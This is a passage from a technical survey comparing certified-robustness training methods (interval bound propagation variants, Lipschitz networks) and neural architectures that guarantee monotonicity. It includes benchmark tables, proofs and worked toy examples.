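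AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, keeps the IBP part of MTL-IBP but replaces the adversarial part with a loss that trains the student to match, on an attacked image, the teacher's class probabilities on the original. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 20% to another, the ideal gap between the student's scores for those classes is log 4 ≈ 1.39, whereas the usual adversarial loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows.

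Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher at a perturbation radius of 2/255. AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy (65.2% against 59.8%), while CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy (81.0% against 79.2%). But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.4% certified accuracy with a different teacher, so most of the gap in certified accuracy probably comes from the teacher and other settings.

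### Current accuracy, and what better tuning changed

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. All the networks except SortNet are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3%, 60.9% | 52.5%, 34.4% | 30.8%, 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2%, 64.4% | 54.9%, 35.0% | 40.6%, 28.9% |
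| TAPS | 77.1%, 64.2% | 50.0%, 35.3% | 30.6%, 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7%, 56.9% | 54.8%, 40.4% | 25.7%, 18.2% |

CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden layers with IBP and the output with CROWN. The TAPS row gives the better result from TAPS and a version that starts from SABR's small box. SortNet is a network designed to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

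The figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned these four methods in 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly adjusted settings by hand until one pair of clean and certified accuracies looked good. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automatic search of 300 trials per method and dataset for the best certified accuracy at every level of clean accuracy. To save time, they used only fast bounds during the search, then checked the best candidates with branch and bound.

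Better tuning changed the ranking of methods. On TinyImageNet, it raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.7% to 30.7%. This is 2.5 points above AD-CERT's 28.2%, which Melis and colleagues had presented as the state of the art by comparison with the older MTL-IBP figure. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier results. Part of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

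At the two smaller radii, SABR was generally best for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255, the four methods were so close that each gave the best balance of the two somewhere in the range. Certified accuracy at this radius has risen slowly, from the 32.0% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018 to 35.8% for the best ReLU network in the table. Nobody has yet retuned CC-Dist and AD-CERT in the same way, so their places in the ranking are uncertain.

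All these figures are probably too high for new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues also did this for comparability, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. At 2/255, every method's results were worse over the whole range.

### What interval analysis can represent

In theory, IBP doesn't restrict which functions a network can represent. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with IBP can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. As with the rewritten toy function, the right weights make the intervals tight. The proof doesn't show that training can find those weights. For some networks, the intervals are provably useless.

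Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example from recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step. The state is a pair of numbers, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15% and adds an input between −ε and ε. The true state never moves further than 4.7ε from zero. But IBP has to enclose the rotated box in a larger, unrotated one at every step, and this enlargement outweighs the shrinking. After 50 steps, the IBP interval has a half-width of about 23,000ε. Carrying the intervals from step to step adds no such error in recurrent networks where each step only multiplies each number in the state by a non-negative factor.

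Rotations cause the same problem in ordinary networks. Twenty affine layers that each rotate a pair of numbers by 45 degrees make two and a half turns in total, so they map a square centred on zero onto itself. IBP widens the square by √2 at each layer, so its final box is 1,024 times as wide as the true square. Orthogonal layers can therefore make IBP's bounds too loose to be useful, even though they keep the ℓ2 product bound exact.

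### Choosing between interval training and Lipschitz layers

The choice of method depends first on the norm. For ℓ2 changes, a designer should use Lipschitz layers. For ℓ∞ changes, IBP-based training is the better starting point at small radii, but a network with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound can do better at larger radii, as SortNet does at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at these larger radii.

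If clean accuracy matters most, a network certified in ℓ2 may be worth considering even for a small ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95 grey levels. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of test images at that ℓ2 radius with 92.7% clean accuracy, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2 grey levels with 79.2% clean accuracy. LipNeXt had the advantage of generated training images and a much larger network.

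Interval training is especially convenient for a machine with a few sensors, because each reading's tolerance can be used as its half-width. Large images are much harder, because each half-width in the first layer sums possible changes from many pixels. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist averaged only 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

Both kinds of network predict quickly, but they differ in how long it takes to certify a new input. A Lipschitz network needs only the margin from its normal output. IBP takes about two extra evaluations, which is still fast enough for live use, but many of the certificates in the table depend on branch and bound, which can take minutes per image. A designer who needs a certificate with every live prediction should therefore judge an IBP-trained network by what fast bounds can certify. The slower verifier is acceptable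 if the certificates are only used to evaluate the network before release, and it may not need a long time limit. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, which reduced the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which settings were best.

Interval training also allows more choice of layers. It works with ordinary convolutions and any activation that never decreases, and needs no orthogonal matrices. The main restriction is depth, because the excess width of the bounds builds up from layer to layer. Kaulen and colleagues tried networks of five to nine layers, and a widened seven-layer network gave many of the best results. Lipschitz layers are better suited to much deeper networks, since LipNeXt worked best with 32 layers.

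## Building networks that are monotone by construction

Lipschitz layers and interval training limit how far an output can move, but not in which direction. To guarantee monotonicity, a designer can choose an architecture that is monotone for any weights. The architecture should also be able to represent as many monotone functions as possible, and the oldest such architecture falls far short of this.

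### Non-negative weights

The oldest recipe makes every weight non-negative and uses an activation that never decreases. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace it to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. The offsets can take any value. The proof takes two lines:

1. If no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of x′, then no entry of Wx + b exceeds the matching entry of Wx′ + b, because every weight in W is non-negative.
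2. A non-decreasing activation preserves this order, so it carries through from layer to layer up to the output.

Computing each weight as |v| or v², where v is an unrestricted number, keeps the weights nonnegative throughout training. Many Lipschitz layers also use a formula to enforce their constraint. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses v².

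ReLU networks with non-negative weights can only produce convex functions, whose slope along any straight line never falls. This is because adding convex functions with non-negative weights and taking the maximum of a convex function and zero both preserve convexity. The function min(x, 1) rises to 1 and then stays flat, so it is monotone but not convex. A convex function's value at x = 1 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2, so every convex approximation of min(x, 1) is off by at least 0.25 somewhere between 0 and 2, however many units or layers the network has. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give √x as another example, with an error of at least 1/8 between 0 and 1.

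These networks cannot approximate some monotone convex functions either. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved this for max(x₁, x₂) in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*. When the weights are non-negative, raising an input can switch ReLU units on but never off, so the output's slopes never decrease. But at (1, 0) the slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ is 1, and raising x₂ to 2 reduces that slope to 0.

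### The trouble with bounded activations

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. It is not convex, so it avoids the problem with ReLU. Runje and Shankaranarayana cite a 2010 proof by Daniels and Velikova that networks with non-negative weights and sigmoid activations can approximate every continuous monotone function on a bounded region, using at most as many hidden layers as there are inputs.

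These networks are hard to train. Sigmoid outputs are all positive, so with non-negative weights their contributions to the next layer add up instead of partly cancelling. If 128 units each output 0.5 and the average weight is 0.1, a unit in the next layer receives an input of 6.4. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.0017, compared with 0.25 at zero, so almost no gradient passes back to the earlier layers.

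Sartor and colleagues measured this effect in untrained networks with 128 units per layer. The average gradient with respect to the weights fell from 0.0019 with four layers to 0.00099 with ten. In non-negative ReLU networks, it instead grew from 3.5 with four layers to 3,311 with ten. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses small initial weights to control this growth, but the networks can still represent only convex functions.

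A sigmoid network also has a highest possible output, which it reaches when every unit is at 1. A sigmoid model of house prices would therefore predict almost the same price for all houses far larger than those in the training data.

### Min–max networks, lattices and integrals

One remedy is to combine linear functions with maxima and minima instead of an activation. Sill's min–max network, from 1997, divides linear units with non-negative weights into groups and computes

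f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ),

where k runs over the groups and j over the units in each group. Raising an input cannot lower any unit, so it cannot lower the maxima or their minimum. Two groups with one unit each, x and the constant 1, give min(x, 1) exactly. Sill proved that these networks can approximate every continuous monotone function on a bounded region.

For each input, however, a single linear unit determines the output, and only that unit receives a gradient. A unit that is never selected never improves. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe these networks as very difficult to train. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a smooth version that Igel published in 2024 repaired this fault. It replaces the maximum of the values aⱼ with

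(1/β)·log Σⱼ exp(β·aⱼ),

and treats the minimum similarly. As *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) shows, the slope of this smooth maximum is a weighted average of the units' slopes. It therefore cannot be negative, and every unit receives some gradient. The price is a rounded corner: with β = 10, the smooth version of min(x, 1) equals 0.93 at x = 1.

A lattice network stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. (This meaning of "lattice" is unrelated to the lattice argument for Lipschitz networks.) With two inputs between 0 and 1 and a value θ at each corner of the square, the output is

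(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The slope in x₁ is a weighted average of θ₁₀ − θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ − θ₀₁, so the output is monotone in x₁ if neither difference is negative. The designer only has to enforce such inequalities between neighbouring grid values. But a grid with two points per input has 2ᵈ values for d inputs, which is 8,192 for the 13 features of COMPAS. Deep lattice networks therefore combine smaller lattices with learned monotone rescalings of single inputs. They still tend to be large. In Runje and Shankaranarayana's comparison on COMPAS, the deep lattice network had 31,403 parameters and their own had 2,317.

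A third approach, which Wehenkel and Louppe introduced in 2019, trains an otherwise unconstrained network g whose output is never negative and integrates it:

f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt.

If f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt and the network g is never negative, then f never falls, because its slope is g. For example, if c = 0 and g is 1 up to t = 1 and 0 afterwards, f equals min(x, 1) for x ≥ 0. The weights inside g can have any sign. A computer has to approximate the integral by evaluating g at many points, which makes each prediction slower. The integral also guarantees monotonicity in only one input. If g(t, x₂) = 2 − x₂, with x₂ between 0 and 2, then f = c + (2 − x₂)·x₁, which rises with x₁ but falls as x₂ rises when x₁ > 0. A model with several monotone inputs therefore needs an integral for each, and a monotone way to combine them.

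### Mixing activations that flatten on different sides

Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the non-negative weights and changed the activations. Each layer uses up to three, each for a share of its units. With ReLU as the starting point, they are:

- ReLU itself, which is flat on the left
- its reflection −ReLU(−t) = min(t, 0), which is flat on the right
- a clipped line, which equals t between −1 and 1 and is flat on both sides

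A single reflected unit gives min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0). The proof that these networks can approximate every continuous monotone function relies on the clipped units, and the number of layers it requires grows with the number of inputs.

Sartor and colleagues proved that the clipped units are unnecessary and that four layers, counting the output layer, are enough for any number of inputs. The weights must be non-negative, and the activations in successive hidden layers must flatten on alternating sides. ReLU and its reflection can together imitate a step:

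ReLU(1 + min(αx, 0)).

For x ≥ 0, the minimum is 0 and the result is 1. For x ≤ −1/α, the result is 0. Between these points, the result rises in a straight line. With α = 10, it rises between −0.1 and 0. A larger α makes the rise steeper.

Mikulincer and Reichman had already proved that four layers are enough for units that compute an exact step, and that two are not. An example adapted from theirs shows why two layers fail. Suppose the output should be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). If a step unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold b is on at (1, 1), then w₁ + w₂ ≥ b. Twice the larger weight is then also at least b, so the unit is on at (2, 0) or (0, 2) as well. With one hidden layer, the output's rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1) therefore cannot exceed the sum of its rises to (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the example requires a rise of 1 to (1, 1) and no rise to the other two points.

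Sartor and colleagues' four-layer construction can fit any finite set of examples that is consistent with monotonicity:

1. The first layer separates each example from every example with a higher value. An example with a higher value must be larger in at least one input, so a step in that input is enough. In the small example, a step at x₂ = 0.5 separates (2, 0) from (1, 1), and a step at x₁ = 0.5 separates (0, 2) from (1, 1).
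2. The second layer combines these steps into a region around each example that contains no example with a higher value. The region for (2, 0) is x₂ < 0.5.
3. For each output value, the third layer marks the points outside all the regions belonging to lower values. Here these are the points where both inputs exceed 0.5, which include only (1, 1).
4. The output layer adds the increase from each value to the next. These increases are never negative, so the output weights can be non-negative.

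The same theorem also applies to ReLU networks whose weights are all zero or negative. Each layer reverses the order of its inputs, so a network with an even number of layers is monotone. Such a network can approximate every continuous monotone function, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot do. This is possible because the negative weights before and after every other ReLU turn it into its reflection, −ReLU(−x). For example, min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a weight of −1 in both layers.

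In practice, choosing the signs or activations in advance is awkward, and networks with constrained weights are sensitive to their starting values. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer in which the sign of each weight selects the activation:

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

Here W⁺ is W with its negative entries replaced by zero, W⁻ is W with its positive entries replaced by zero, and σ is ReLU or another activation that never decreases and flattens on at least one side. The first term never decreases as x increases, because σ(x) never decreases and its weights are non-negative. The same is true of the second term, because σ(−x) never increases and its weights are zero or negative. The layer is therefore monotone for every matrix W. With ReLU, a positive weight's contribution is constant for negative inputs, and a negative weight's is constant for positive inputs. For example, if the layer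 receives x − 1, a weight of −1 and an offset of 1 produce min(x, 1).

In the gradient test, these networks had an average gradient of 0.010 with four layers and 1.26 with ten, so they avoided both the tiny gradients of the sigmoid networks and the exploding gradients of the non-negative ReLU networks. They trained well from the default starting weights of a standard software package. The layer needs a second matrix multiplication, but Sartor and colleagues saw no slowdown in their tests. It is not yet known whether activations that flatten on neither side, such as leaky ReLU, can also work.

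### Adding a line to a Lipschitz network

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, found a construction that provides a Lipschitz bound and monotonicity together. It starts with a network g whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ, then adds λ times every input that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·Σ xᵢ, summed over the monotone inputs.

The slope of f in each of those inputs lies between 0 and 2λ. The toy network has slopes of 0, 2 and −1, so λ = 2 is large enough. Adding 2x turns the slopes into 2, 4 and 1, and the outputs at x = 1, 2 and 3 change from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 5 and 6.

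The designer trains g with the line already in place, because adding it to a finished network would distort the predictions. Where the output should be flat, g learns a slope of −λ. For example, to represent min(x, 1) with λ = 0.5, g needs a slope of 0.5 below x = 1 and −0.5 above it.

The bound has to apply to each slope separately. This is the same as a Lipschitz constant of λ in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes in all the inputs. An ℓ2 bound of λ would also make f monotone, but it would exclude some useful functions. For f to be flat in two monotone inputs at once, g would need slopes of −λ in both, giving a gradient of length √2·λ, which exceeds the ℓ2 bound. Under that bound, the two slopes of f can never both be below 0.29λ at the same point.

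To enforce the ℓ1 bound, Kitouni and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute weights in each column of each matrix, so that the product of the limits is λ. This bound can be as loose as the product of spectral norms. In the toy network, the largest column sum of absolute weights is 3 in each matrix, so the product is 9, although the network's steepest slope is 2. Adding the line with λ = 9 would change the slopes to 9, 11 and 8, and the network would have to learn a strong downward slope just to cancel the line.

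The activation also matters, because f can be flat only where g reaches its steepest permitted slope, and ReLU networks with limited norms struggle to reach it. Kitouni and colleagues therefore use GroupSort. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, the longer paper that followed, notes that nobody had proved universal approximation for the column limits. Under the slightly different limits in Anil and colleagues' theorem, f can approximate every monotone function whose slopes stay between 0 and 2λ.

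The designer has to choose λ in advance. If it is too small, the model cannot fit steep parts of the true relation, but increasing it weakens the Lipschitz guarantee. Rescaling an input gives it a different limit from the others. The guarantee is easy to use when each input has its own tolerance, because the output can change by at most 2λ times the change in each monotone input, plus λ times the change in each of the others.

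### Leaving the other inputs free

In the Lipschitz construction, the designer can exempt an input from the monotonicity constraint by omitting it from the sum. The output's slope with respect to that input can then lie anywhere between −λ and λ. Subtracting an input instead of adding it makes the output decrease as that input increases.

In networks with constrained weights, only the first layer has to change to handle a mix of increasing, decreasing and free inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana label these inputs 1, −1 and 0 respectively, and the first layer uses |w| for increasing inputs, −|w| for decreasing ones and w for free ones. All later weights stay non-negative. This does not restrict how the output depends on a free input b, because it is equivalent to giving the network both b and −b as increasing inputs. Raising b lowers −b, so the output can either rise or fall.

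Free inputs can also pass through a separate unconstrained network, such as an image classifier without its last layer, whose outputs then enter the monotone layers. The designer must ensure that no monotone input reaches the unconstrained network, even indirectly. Suppose a house-price model is monotone in floor area but also has a free input for rooms per square metre. The guarantee applies only when area changes and that ratio stays fixed. Enlarging a real house without adding rooms lowers the ratio, so the predicted price could still fall.

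### What monotonicity costs in size

A monotone architecture that can approximate every monotone function may still need many more units than an unconstrained network. Mikulincer and Reichman showed that networks of step units with non-negative weights can fit any n examples with d inputs that are consistent with monotonicity, using four layers and dn + 2n units. However, some sets of examples need at least n units in the first layer alone. Unconstrained deep networks can fit n examples with only on the order of √n units.

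The worst case is far more extreme. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotone function that unconstrained networks can approximate closely with polynomially many units in d. A network of step units with non-negative weights needs exponentially many to get within an error of ½. Negative weights play a similar role to the NOT operation in logic circuits, and the proof starts from a known result that banning NOT can make a circuit exponentially larger even when the function it computes is monotone.

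Non-negative ReLU networks can also need more depth. Bakaev and colleagues show that the function

ReLU(x₃ + ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁)))

needs three hidden layers, and that the version with n inputs needs n. An ordinary ReLU network can represent any of these functions with two hidden layers.

These lower bounds apply only when every unit is monotone, so they don't cover the integral or Lipschitz constructions, in which the weights of g can be negative. They also don't show that real tasks resemble the worst case. A Lipschitz-plus-linear network with 37 parameters reached 69.3% accuracy on COMPAS in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, so size is not an obstacle on that dataset.

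### New designs from 2026

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) extends Sill's design with Max-Monotone Networks. Each branch takes the maximum of several linear units with non-negative weights, then passes the result through its own small monotone network. One extra branch starts from the largest input. The output is the minimum over all the branches. The small network can apply a learned curve to the maximum, which makes each branch more flexible than the piecewise linear branches of a min–max network. Alavi and colleagues proved that the design can approximate every continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on inputs between 0 and 1. They developed it to prove that systems such as traffic networks stay within safe limits, and it has no published results on the usual tabular datasets.

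Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, instead place a learned curve on every connection between units. Each curve is a spline, a smooth chain of polynomial pieces, and it is increasing if its coefficients are in increasing order. To ensure this, the network learns unrestricted numbers ω and sets the coefficients to

ω₁, ω₁ + exp(ω₂), ω₁ + exp(ω₂) + exp(ω₃), …

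Exponentials also keep the connection weights positive. The main attraction is being able to plot each curve and see how one unit affects the next. Krasnov and colleagues warn that very large values of ω can make training numerically unstable.

Other recent work extends monotonicity to sequences, such as a borrower's monthly payment record. Constraining the weights to be non-negative works here too, because a recurrent network applies the same monotone layer at each step. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports that a credit bureau has patented such a network.

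### How the methods compare on tabular data

Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods on five datasets. The table gives accuracy for COMPAS, Loan Defaulter and Heart Disease. For Blog Feedback and AutoMPG it gives the prediction error, so lower is better.

| Method | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Heart Disease | Blog Feedback | AutoMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | – | 0.176 | – |
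| Ordinary network, proved monotone after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | 0.159 | – |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Min–max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Scalable monotonic network (Kim and Lee, 2024) | 69.3% | 65.0% | 88% | 0.150 | 7.44 |
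| Lipschitz network plus a line | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Sign-dependent layer | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |

The sign-dependent layer comes first or ties for first on every dataset, but many of the gaps are too small to matter. On COMPAS, the nine methods' accuracies range from 67.8% to 69.5%. If a fifth of the dataset's 6,172 records form the test set, that range amounts to about 21 people, and each accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Comparing methods on the same people reduces the uncertainty, but if two methods give different predictions for 10% of those people, the gap between their accuracies still has a standard error of 0.9 points. Most of the published uncertainties for COMPAS are only 0.1 to 0.3 points because they measure variation between training runs, not variation from who is in the test set.

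Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Runje and Shankaranarayana list a network with non-negative weights at 67.3% on COMPAS, while Sartor and colleagues' version reached 69.3%. This 2-point difference is larger than the range of the whole column. Runje and Shankaranarayana also report the average of the best five of ten runs, which makes their method look better than it would in a typical run. Min–max networks improved similarly. Krasnov and colleagues list Igel's smooth version at 69.5% and their own spline network at 69.6%, and they warn against reading their small error bars as tight confidence intervals.

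Some differences are probably real. On Loan Defaulter, the trees trail the best networks by 1.7 points. The dataset has about half a million records, so testing on a fifth of them would give a standard error of only 0.15 points. On AutoMPG, the deep lattice network's typical error is about 3.7 miles per gallon, compared with 2.7 for the sign-dependent layer, but the top three methods are too close to separate. Blog Feedback is a weak test of monotone designs because so few of its features are monotone.

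None of the nine methods is an unconstrained network, so the table can't show how much enforcing monotonicity reduces a network's accuracy. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) reports 63.6% accuracy on COMPAS for XGBoost without monotonicity constraints, about 5 points below the constrained trees in the table. But that paper uses a different test procedure, so the gap isn't evidence that the constraints help.

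Kitouni and colleagues compare constrained and unconstrained models directly on a simplified particle-physics task with two inputs. The unconstrained network had an AUC of 0.94, while monotone trees and the Lipschitz construction both had 0.93. This suggests that the constraints reduce performance only slightly, at least on that task. Krasnov and colleagues report a very large benefit from monotonicity on artificial data with six inputs, but their unconstrained spline network had failed. Its mean squared error was 16,063, compared with 0.05 for the monotone network. The target values all lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. A well-trained unconstrained network would be a fairer comparison.

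A designer should therefore train an unconstrained version of the model on the same data and choose among monotone methods mainly by the application's other requirements. For tabular data, constrained boosted trees are a sensible first attempt. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes them as the de facto standard in credit modelling and cites a benchmark in which deep networks did no better than boosted trees on credit data. If the model must be a neural network, for example because some inputs are images, the sign-dependent layer is a good default because it needs no special starting weights and no limit on the slope. The Lipschitz construction is the better choice when the output must also be insensitive to small errors in the inputs.

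## Constraining an ordinary network only in chosen regions

Monotone architectures guarantee monotonicity for every input and any weights. A designer who wants to keep an ordinary network can instead guarantee monotonicity only in the regions where the application needs it, by proving that it holds for the trained weights, adjusting the weights, or correcting the network's outputs.

### Searching for a falling slope

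A ReLU network has a constant slope within each activation pattern, so it is monotone over a box if no pattern that occurs there has a negative slope. Liu and colleagues search for such a pattern with a mixed-integer program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each hidden unit i has a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the unit is on. With one hidden layer, the slope in input j is

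Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ·zᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ is the unit's weight on that input and aᵢ is its output weight. Suppose the unit's input hᵢ stays between lᵢ and uᵢ over the box, with lᵢ at most 0 and uᵢ at least 0. Two inequalities then link zᵢ to the input:

hᵢ ≤ uᵢ·zᵢ and hᵢ ≥ lᵢ·(1 − zᵢ).

Setting zᵢ = 0 forces hᵢ to be at most 0, and setting zᵢ = 1 forces it to be at least 0.

For the toy network on the box from 0 to 3, the slope is 2z₁ − 3z₂. The inequalities exclude the impossible pattern with only the right-hand unit on, so the minimum is −1. The solver returns a point beyond x = 1 where this slope occurs. On the box from 0 to 1, the program again returns −1, but this is a false alarm because the right-hand unit's input is exactly zero at x = 1, and the inequalities then allow the unit to count as on. Ending the box at 0.99 removes the false alarm.

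The solver uses branch and bound, so it doesn't usually have to try every pattern. It can also stop early with a valid lower bound on the slope, and that bound proves monotonicity if it isn't negative. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues checked networks with 100 hidden units in less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine. They consider an exact search impractical at around 1,000 units.

For deeper networks, the method checks each block of two layers separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. But this test can reject a monotone network, such as one in which two successive blocks each reverse the order of their inputs.

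### Training until the proof succeeds

The search becomes a training method when the designer repeats three steps.

1. Train with a squared penalty on negative slopes, starting with λ = 1. Liu and colleagues apply it at 1,024 random points, drawn afresh from the box at each training step.
2. Search for a negative slope.
3. If the search cannot rule one out, multiply λ by 10 and train again.

The plain penalty always left a minimum slope slightly below zero, like the −0.05 in the earlier toy example. Liu and colleagues therefore add a small positive number b to the penalty. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², is constant for slopes above −b, so it doesn't push those slopes upwards. Using max(0, b − slope)² instead would fix this.

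Networks trained this way can be monotone without following a simple rule for the signs of their weights. In one such network, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths. The method also works with images. On a chest X-ray dataset with two monotone patient features, it reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for a deep lattice network, though the difference is within the sampling error for 1,122 test patients.

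Alif and Afrin's *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) reported less encouraging results for penalties in federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. The networks, built for six tabular tasks, had two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units. A mixed-integer search over the whole network did not finish within 90 seconds per monotonicity rule, even with only 80 on–off variables. Alif and Afrin switched to a random search for violations, followed by branch and bound with interval bounds for 30 seconds per rule.

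No network trained with a penalty passed any rule. The search found real violations for 71% of the rules when the penalty used random points from the box, and for 63% when training also used known violations. The remaining rules were undecided. Networks that were monotone by construction passed every rule, and on every task their AUC was within 0.005 of an unconstrained network's.

The networks trained on known violations broke a rule in at most 0.19% of the box, with 95% confidence, based on 10,000 random checks per network. But the violations found in these networks had slopes of −0.10 to −0.19 log-odds per standard deviation of the feature, which is large enough to matter to the person affected.

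Alif and Afrin's results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because Alif and Afrin did not aim for a positive slope or retrain until a check succeeded. But their results do show that a heavy penalty alone is unlikely to produce a network that passes the check. For a small tabular model, a monotone architecture is simpler.

A proof also covers only the weights that the solver checked, so any update to the network requires a new proof. For example, ReLU(2x) and −3·ReLU(2 − x) never decrease as x increases, but averaging their weights and offsets, as federated learning does, gives −ReLU(x/2 + 1), which decreases for x above −2.

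### Correcting predictions with an envelope

COMET (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*) can make predictions monotone even if the network fails the check. It replaces each prediction with an "envelope" of the network's outputs. The upper envelope at x is the network's highest output over all inputs in the box whose monotone features are no larger than those of x and whose other features are the same. Raising a monotone feature only adds inputs to this set, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope is the lowest output over inputs in the box whose monotone features are at least as large as those of x, again with the other features the same.

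On the box from 0 to 3, the toy network's upper envelope rises to 2 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The lower envelope is 0 everywhere because the network's output returns to 0 at x = 3. If the box ended at 2, the lower envelope would be min(2x, 1). The result can therefore depend heavily on the choice of envelope and box. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

COMET computes the envelope only at the input being predicted. A solver searches over all the monotone features together to find the smaller input with the highest output. On AutoMPG this added a few seconds per prediction, and the time grew with the size of the network. Finding the worst violation anywhere in the box took 48 minutes for a single feature, because the solver had to search over pairs of inputs.

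The ordinary networks often violated monotonicity. Up to half the examples in AutoMPG had a counterexample, an input that proved a violation, and up to 98% did in another dataset. Correcting the predictions hardly affected accuracy. The mean squared error on AutoMPG was 9.33 before correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 afterwards, depending on which features had to be monotone.

COMET can also use counterexamples in training. For each training example, it finds the inputs that determine the two envelopes and adds them to the training data for the next round. In regression, it labels the example and its counterexamples with the average of their predictions. In classification, it gives the counterexamples the example's class. This removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data on average, but because some remained, the envelope is still necessary for a guarantee.

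Counterexample training reduced the error on a dataset of Boston house prices from 14.37 to 11.66 when the predicted price had to fall as crime rose, and adding the envelope reduced it to 11.07. On AutoMPG with three monotone features, the full method had an error of 8.81, compared with 7.34 for the sign-dependent layer, which needs no solver when it makes predictions. COMET is most useful when the designer can't replace an existing network and each prediction can take a few seconds.

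### Making the network affine in one region

A designer can avoid searching through activation patterns by ensuring that the region contains only one pattern. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) does this layer by layer for any polytope with known corners.

1. Pass the corners through the layer's weights and offsets to get each unit's input at every corner.
2. If a unit is on at some corners and off at others, choose one of the two states and shift the unit's offset just enough to put all the corners in that state.
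3. Apply ReLU and pass the results to the next layer.

In the first layer, each unit's input is an affine function, so its highest and lowest values over the polytope occur at corners. If no unit switches between corners, none switches anywhere inside, so the whole layer is affine in the region and the same argument applies to the next layer.

In the toy network, the left-hand unit is on at both ends of the region from 0.5 to 1.2. The right-hand unit's input rises from −0.5 to 0.2, so it switches on partway through the region. Lowering its offset by 0.2 keeps it off throughout the region and makes the network f(x) = 2x there. Raising its offset by 0.5 instead keeps it on throughout and gives f(x) = 1.5 − x.

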